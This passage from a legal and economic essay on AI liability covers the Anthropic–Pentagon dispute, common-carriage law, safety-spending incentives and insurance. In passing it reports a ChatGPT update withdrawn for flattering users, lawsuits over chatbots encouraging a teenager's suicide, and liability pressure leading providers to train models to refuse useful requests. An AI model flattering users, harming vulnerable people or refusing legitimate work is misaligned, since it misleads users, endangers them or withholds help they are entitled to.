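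The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. The institute quotes its lawyer, Joel Thayer, who accepts that a company may decline the Pentagon's business but says it cannot become embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Anthropic answers that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

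Thayer's argument would be strong against a supplier that withdrew in the middle of an operation, but it is weaker against limits that the department knew about when it began using Claude. Anthropic also offered to help the department move to another supplier, and Judge Lin agreed that the department may choose any supplier it likes. The dispute is about what else the government may do to a company that refuses. Ramzanali and Rajan's neutrality rule would probably allow Anthropic's two restrictions if every similar customer had to accept them, but the strong form of carriage would not allow them.

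### Whether the Constitution allows forced service

Judge Lin protected Anthropic's right to criticise the government, which is different from a right to turn customers away. If Congress required providers to serve everyone, the providers would probably argue that the law forced them to speak, or to assist speech they opposed.

The U.S. Supreme Court considered a similar argument in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994). Congress had required cable companies to carry local television stations. The Court agreed that cable companies are speakers, because they choose which channels to offer. But the law applied regardless of what the stations broadcast, so the government had to meet only an intermediate standard, showing that the law served an important purpose unrelated to suppressing speech and did not restrict substantially more speech than necessary. The cable company's control of the wire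 into a subscriber's home, which let it cut off other speakers, influenced the Court. The Court sent the case back for more evidence and narrowly upheld the law in 1997.

Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in 2021 that some large online platforms resemble common carriers, and that a law limiting their right to exclude people might be constitutional. He made the argument in a separate opinion in *Biden v. Knight First Amendment Institute*. The case concerned Donald Trump's blocking of critics on Twitter, and the Court dismissed it because he had left office. No other justice joined Thomas's opinion, and it is not binding.

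In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws to stop large platforms from removing or playing down certain posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. Justice Elena Kagan nevertheless wrote for the majority that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts under its own standards, and that a state may not interfere just to achieve a better balance of views. The Court did not decide whether the same is true of services such as direct messaging.

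A law requiring a provider to sell API access to a rival's coding tool has much in common with the cable law. It would apply whatever the tool's users wrote, and few people would mistake their code for the provider's opinions. Congress could defend it as a way to protect competition. The provider's best reply would be that most deployers can switch to another model, so it has nothing like the control that the single wire gave cable operators in *Turner*.

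A law requiring models to answer every lawful question would be much harder to defend because it would override the provider's decisions, including moral ones, about what its model should write. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Court held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites whose message she rejected. A provider could argue that a duty to produce racist propaganda on request would be just as objectionable. That argument depends on courts treating a model's output as the provider's expression, which they have not settled. The provider's claim would be weaker if it let the model write the same material for one customer but not for another.

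## How each rule changes spending on safety

A provider has to decide how much to spend on making its model safe, whether or not it may choose its customers. Liability affects that decision by changing what an accident would cost the provider. Economists have compared the basic liability rules for drivers, restaurants and factories, and most of their analysis also applies to AI.

### How careful to be, and how much to do

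Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, separated two decisions: how carefully to do something, and how much of it to do.

Suppose a company spends x on care, which leaves a probability p(x) of an accident that causes harm h. The expected cost to society is x + p(x)h, and the best level of care minimizes this sum. A strictly liable company pays both parts of the sum, so it chooses that level. Under negligence, a company chooses the same level if the courts require it, because spending less would make it liable and spending more would gain it nothing.

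Negligence and strict liability differ in how much of a risky activity they encourage. A careful driver who hits a pedestrian owes nothing under negligence, so the driver has no reason to count that risk when deciding whether to make a trip. A strictly liable driver would count it, because he would have to pay for the harm. Likewise, a taxi firm that pays only for careless accidents will charge fares that leave out the cost of the harm its careful drivers cause, and people will take too many taxis. For a model provider, the activity is releasing models and selling answers. Under negligence, the price of API access would not include the cost of harm that reasonable care fails to prevent.

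Market pressure can sometimes replace liability. In Shavell's example of food poisoning, diners who know how risky each restaurant is will pay more to eat at a clean one. If they know only the average risk, a clean restaurant can't charge more than a dirty one and has no reason to stay clean. The six-person firm may be able to compare the error rates of several models, but the woman using its application probably can't. The cyclist buys nothing from anyone in the chain, so she has no influence through the market.

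### A $16 million safeguard

Suppose a provider's model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. A safeguard that costs $16 million a year would cut the chance to 0.03%. Expected harm would fall from $100 million to $30 million a year, so the safeguard is well worth its cost to society. Whether the provider buys it depends on the liability rule and on how much the provider could pay after a disaster.

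| Rule | Expected liability without the safeguard | Expected liability with it | Saving | Does the provider buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity | $0 | $0 | $0 | No |
| Strict liability, able to pay in full | $100 million | $30 million | $70 million | Yes |
| Strict liability, able to pay only $20 billion | $20 million | $6 million | $14 million | No |
| Negligence, able to pay only $20 billion | $20 million | $0 | $20 million | Yes |

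The provider with $20 billion loses everything whether a disaster causes $20 billion or $100 billion of harm, so it ignores four-fifths of the larger amount. Shavell (1986) analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, named after the lawyers' term for a defendant that cannot pay what a court orders. Negligence gives such a provider a stronger incentive to take care, because a careful provider owes nothing, while under strict liability it would still owe everything it has after a disaster it had tried to prevent. In this example, a provider must have about $23 billion to lose before it buys the safeguard under strict liability, but only $16 billion under negligence.

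Product liability could affect safety spending as negligence does or as strict liability does, depending on the test the court applies. If the court weighed risks against benefits, it would probably find no design defect in a model with the safeguard, so the provider would face much the same choice as under negligence. Under a truly strict test, the provider would be in the same position as the strictly liable companies in the table.

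Ramakrishnan relies on the same reasoning to prefer negligence for catastrophic risks, but one of his examples shows its limits. A developer with $5 billion faces a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of harm. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and cuts the chance to 1%, an advanced one costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1%. The comprehensive programme is easily the best for society. But if courts required it, the developer would do better to buy the basic programme and accept $50 million of expected liability, for a total of $60 million. If courts required only the advanced programme, the developer would buy it. So when a company cannot pay for the harm it might cause, requiring the ideal level of care may lead to less care than requiring a cheaper level.

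The ranking of the two rules is also less settled than it appears in the table. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability can produce more care than negligence when care requires money rather than effort. One reason is that victims can't collect money a company has already spent on safety, which makes care slightly cheaper for a company that expects to lose everything in a disaster. With a disaster as unlikely as the one in the table, that effect is worth less than $5,000 a year.

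The example assumes that the provider knows the odds, cares only about expected cost, pays no lawyers and loses no customers after a disaster. It also assumes that the victims can prove which model harmed them.

Above all, it assumes that courts can identify due care. If a court would excuse the provider more than one time in five for leaving out the safeguard, the expected saving under negligence would fall below $16 million and the provider would not buy the safeguard. Strict liability does not require courts to identify due care. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) adds that negligence gives no incentive to take precautions that a court cannot observe, such as how often a driver checks the mirror. A provider's equivalent might be how attentively its staff read the transcripts of safety tests. But a company that fears a court will underestimate its care may take more care than is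 worthwhile.

### Benefits to others and harm that nobody can trace

Suppose the model in the example earns its provider $40 million a year before safety costs. Under strict liability, a provider that could pay in full would face $46 million in costs, $16 million for the safeguard and $30 million in remaining liability, so it would not release the model. Under negligence, it would pay only for the safeguard and would release the model. If nobody else gained from the model, the release would leave society $6 million worse off, which is Shavell's objection to negligence. But if other people gained $25 million for which the provider received nothing, society would be $19 million better off with the release, and strict liability would have prevented it.

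Ramakrishnan thinks foundation models are usually of the second kind, because a technology with so many uses benefits many people who never pay the developer. Shavell and Weil would keep strict liability and subsidise these benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not stop a provider from training its model to refuse a useful request, such as one for computer code that a few users might misuse. The subsidy would have to reward particular kinds of answer, which would be very hard to administer. He also expects strict liability to influence which markets providers enter. A company might sell to businesses and avoid consumer chatbots simply because consumers include more people with mental illness.

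Providers also have less reason to spend on safety when victims may be unable to prove causation. If victims could trace the disaster to the provider's model only half the time, the provider with $20 billion would face $10 million of expected liability under negligence and would not spend $16 million on the safeguard to avoid it. A strictly liable provider able to pay in full would still buy the safeguard, because doing so would cut its expected liability by $35 million.

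An equal-access duty affects safety spending indirectly. If stopping the provider from favouring its own applications reduced its value from $20 billion to $15 billion, it would have less to lose and would no longer buy the safeguard under negligence. The duty might also prevent the provider from turning away a customer with no clinician, a precaution that costs little more than the lost fees. Checking all that customer's answers instead could cost a great deal. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* suggests that policies that make deployers compete harder on price can reduce their profit from each improvement to a model, so they spend less on fine-tuning. That study measures quality in general, and safety may respond differently.

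### Looking for risks and disclosing them

Unlike the provider in the example, real providers have to find out how dangerous their models are, and Ramakrishnan argues that liability gives them reasons not to. Suppose a provider is deciding whether to study the effects of long conversations on delusional users. If the study found harm, injured people could use it to show that the model had caused their injuries and that the company knew of the danger. Showing that the company knew might bring punitive damages, an additional sum intended to punish and deter. The company could present the study as proof of its diligence, but its lawyers might still prefer that the company not carry it out.

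Makers of chemicals and cars have the same temptation, but regulators require them to test their products and report hazards. American law requires much less of AI developers, and society relies heavily on them to discover the risks because they employ most of the experts.

Strict liability would not remove the problem, because evidence that a model causes harm would become even more damaging to its developer once plaintiffs no longer had to prove carelessness. The developer might also prefer a form of release that leaves no evidence. Victims of a cyberattack can trace the model more easily if the attacker used it through an API that keeps logs than if the attacker downloaded its weights, so liability can reward the riskier form of release. Under a negligence rule, a court can at least treat a reckless choice of release as careless.

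Sharkey takes nearly the opposite view, that lawsuits reveal information. She quotes the U.S. Supreme Court's observation that the Food and Drug Administration has limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, and that injury suits uncover hazards the agency has missed.

Both effects are plausible, and they operate at different times. The company controls what it investigates and writes down before anyone sues. Once someone does, the plaintiff's lawyers can demand its documents, though not the results of tests it decided not to run. The Raine family's complaint alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, a claim the public might never have heard without a lawsuit. Ramakrishnan also cites research finding that private lawyers' investigations had helped start car recalls.

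A legislature could try to correct this. Ramakrishnan suggests that a developer that loses a case should pay extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors who had failed to hire investigators could be personally liable. He doubts these changes would be enough, which is one reason he wants regulators to require the investigation in advance.

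### Weil's case for strict liability

Weil would hold developers of advanced AI strictly liable and let courts award punitive damages even when a developer had not been malicious or reckless. He also favours compulsory insurance. When no known precaution could have prevented a failure, he writes, negligence law "has no purchase" because a court cannot name anything the developer should have done. Strict liability would still make the developer consider whether to release the model at all.

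Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a model despite a serious and unpredictable danger can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court accepted that a drug company may be negligent for selling a drug that is too dangerous for anyone to use. He has also found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers argue instead that they took reasonable precautions. His answer is convincing for a chatbot that encourages a child's suicide, since few juries would accept unpredictability as an excuse. It is less convincing for a danger that looked small at release, because a jury would have to decide that releasing the model at all was unreasonable.

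The punitive damages are meant to address harm that a provider couldn't pay for. Weil would charge the provider for the risk of catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it. In the example of the $16 million safeguard, the provider couldn't pay for $80 billion of the possible harm. Suppose that for every disaster there are 100 minor accidents with the same cause, and that the safeguard prevents both in the same proportion. The safeguard would then cut the yearly chance of a minor accident from 10% to 3%. If a court added $800 million in punitive damages to each minor accident, the safeguard would save the provider another $56 million in expected payments. With the $14 million it already saved under strict liability, the total would be $70 million, equal to the reduction in expected harm.

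No court could know the ratio of 100 to one with any confidence, and the first accident might be the disaster. The U.S. Constitution is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. If the minor accident had caused $10 million of harm, an award of $800 million would be 80 times that. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court added that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case, and Weil's awards would be based largely on harm that had not happened to anyone.

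Large damages awards can also temporarily increase risk. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer expecting a ruinous judgment may "gamble for resurrection" by racing to release a more powerful model, since it has little left to lose and might earn enough to survive.

### When the provider and the deployer both spend

A table that covers only one company leaves out the deployer. If the provider had to pay the cyclist in full, the six-person firm would have less reason to hire a pharmacist, and if only the firm had to pay, the provider would have less reason to correct the model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes from Shavell's work that when several parties can reduce a risk, any party that faces no liability will invest too little in safety.

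*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak safety rule for deployers can make a product less safe. A small numerical version of the paper's model, with a fixed division of revenue, shows how. Suppose each unit of safety brings in $4 million, which the provider and the deployer share equally. A company's cost is $1 million times the square of the number of units it adds, so one unit costs $1 million and two cost $4 million. With no regulation, each company adds one unit, so the product has two units of safety and each company makes $3 million.

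Suppose a regulator requires the deployer's product to have at least 1.6 units of safety. The provider can stop spending on safety, because the deployer must reach 1.6 by itself. The provider then makes $3.2 million instead of $3 million, the deployer's profit falls to $0.64 million, and the product's safety falls from two units to 1.6. Requiring the provider to contribute at least one unit would prevent this. Laufer and colleagues find that suitable standards for both companies can improve safety and leave both better off.

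The result is about minimum standards, but a court could create a similar problem by holding only deployers liable and requiring little of them.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, adds competition between deployers and finds no such backfiring. In the model, one provider serves several competing firms that deploy its AI, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Competition generally makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the whole industry's profits. The provider may spend too little, because it receives only part of the gain. Suppose extra training would cost the provider $5 million and save ten agencies $1 million each. If it could recover only 40% of the $10 million through higher fees, it would get back $4 million and would not do the training.

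Tsoy finds that if a legislature moved part of the existing liability from the deploying agencies to the provider, spending on safety would stay the same, because the provider would raise its fees. New liability, by contrast, raises spending if safety work can reduce the accidents in question. If many accidents would happen even with a perfectly trained model, new liability mostly reduces sales and profits, and spending on safety may fall.

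These results depend on assumptions that often don't hold for the six-person firm. Tsoy lets the provider and the agencies bargain over fees and assumes that everyone can pay damages. The firm probably buys API access at a list price and could go bankrupt after one accident. In that case, moving liability to the provider would matter, because the provider has money to lose. Tsoy also excludes catastrophes from the analysis.

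### Evidence from factories, implants and vaccines

In a 1993 study, W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared American manufacturers in the early 1980s by what they paid for product liability insurance. They found that average liability costs raised spending on research and development, relative to sales, by about 15%, while very high costs lowered it. This fits the idea that moderate liability encourages companies to design safer products while extreme liability drives them out of the market. But Viscusi and Moore measured all research spending, not just spending on safety, and companies in dangerous industries may have spent more on research for other reasons.

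Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied a sudden increase in liability risk. In the late 1980s a small company called Vitek sold jaw implants containing Teflon, and many of the implants broke down inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the raw material for a few cents an implant. DuPont won nearly all the cases but spent tens of millions of dollars on them. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants alarmed other suppliers at about the same time, and several large chemical companies stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

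Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after 1990. Implant patents fell by about 36% relative to the others. In 1998 Congress gave suppliers of implant materials much stronger protection from lawsuits.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to a model provider's situation, because DuPont was a component supplier. It suggests that a supplier's liability can reduce innovation by the businesses that depend on it. A provider might similarly stop letting deployers use its model for medical questions. It would be less likely than DuPont to leave the market altogether, because models are its main business, whereas implants brought DuPont very little money. Patents also don't directly measure safety. Some of the implants that were never developed might have helped patients, and others might have failed as Vitek's did.

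The vaccine scheme of 1986 is the best-known example of an alternative to liability. The U.S. Supreme Court described the background in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). People filed nine product liability suits over the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market, and the third estimated that its possible liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

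Congress responded by creating a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, that compensates people for recognised vaccine injuries without proof of fault. An injured person must apply to the fund before suing the manufacturer, and cannot sue over the vaccine's design at all. In a 2015 study that Ramakrishnan cites, the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom credits this protection from lawsuits with reviving the market. Research increased, several new vaccines won approval, and prices partly stabilised.

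The scheme's effect on safety is less clear. A whooping cough vaccine with fewer side effects replaced the old one for American infants in the 1990s, after manufacturers had gained legal protection, which is evidence against the fear that a protected industry stops improving its products. But Japan had used such a vaccine since 1981, and manufacturers had not introduced it for American infants before 1986 either, when they faced the threat of lawsuits. Manufacturers also needed a licence for every vaccine, and the 1986 law required doctors to report injuries. A model provider with the same immunity would have no comparable regulator, and the people it harmed would have no compensation fund.

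### What OpenAI and Character.AI changed

Both companies introduced new protections soon after families sued them. Character.AI announced several on 22 October 2024, the day Megan Garcia filed her lawsuit. It planned to change its models for users under 18 and to notify people after an hour on the app. It had recently begun directing people to a suicide helpline when they mentioned self-harm. It later added a separate model for teenagers and reports for parents. In October 2025 it said it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November.

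Adam Raine's family sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. A week later the company announced parental controls, which it introduced at the end of September. It also announced a system to estimate users' ages. In October it said it had worked with more than 170 clinicians, and that an updated model fell short of the company's standards in sensitive conversations 65% to 80% less often than before.

The timing suggests that the lawsuits mattered but doesn't prove it, because OpenAI had begun to change ChatGPT before the Raine family sued. In April 2025 it withdrew an update that had made the chatbot flatter people, and in early August it added reminders to take breaks and said it was working on better ways to detect distress. OpenAI may already have been preparing some of the later changes.

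Both companies also faced pressure from regulators, legislators, parents and the press. In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, and parents testified in the Senate. California passed a law on such chatbots in October. On 28 October two senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors, and the next day Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s. Newspapers had covered the deaths throughout. Meta restricted what its chatbots could discuss with teenagers in August 2025, after press reports and the start of a Senate inquiry.

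Lawsuits and publicity are hard to separate, since the newspapers learned much of what they reported from the complaints. A better test would compare similar companies before and after a lawsuit that named only some of them, as Galasso and Luo compared implants with other devices. Internal documents could also show why managers approved a change. Even then, the announcements would show only that the companies had acted, not that the measures worked. Parental controls protect only teenagers whose parents set them up, and a company worried about a jury may prefer measures that are easy to describe in court.

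### Insurers that exclude AI

Insurance could partly solve the problem of a provider that can't pay for the harm it causes. If the provider in the example had to insure against the whole $100 billion, its premium would reflect all the harm, and the insurer could offer a discount of up to $70 million for using the safeguard, which would easily pay for it. But the insurer would have to check that the provider was using it. Shavell (2004) concludes in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it but weakens the incentive for care when they can't. Compulsory insurance may also keep small companies out of an activity they could carry out safely.

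Many insurers have moved to exclude AI risks. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drew up a broad exclusion of AI claims for several kinds of business policy in 2025. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG and Great American had also asked regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no current plans to use them.

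Insurers worry most about one flaw causing thousands of claims at once. They can cover unrelated car crashes because the number each year is fairly predictable, but claims over one faulty model would arrive together. Insurers also have few past AI claims to base prices on. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though some people familiar with the policy put the figure much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 0.3% of the harm in the example.

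A few insurers sell AI cover. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI product performs worse than expected. Armilla assesses the product first, which gives the buyer a reason to improve it. Such a policy would suit a deployer like the six-person firm better than a provider facing catastrophic losses.

An ordinary business policy may exclude the cyclist's claim, leaving her with no insurer to pay in the firm's place. The owners might then take more care, since any loss would be theirs, but a company with $10,000 in the bank can lose no more than that. If the provider is jointly liable, it will have to pay more of her $40,000 claim, so it will have a stronger reason to ask its deployers what insurance they carry.
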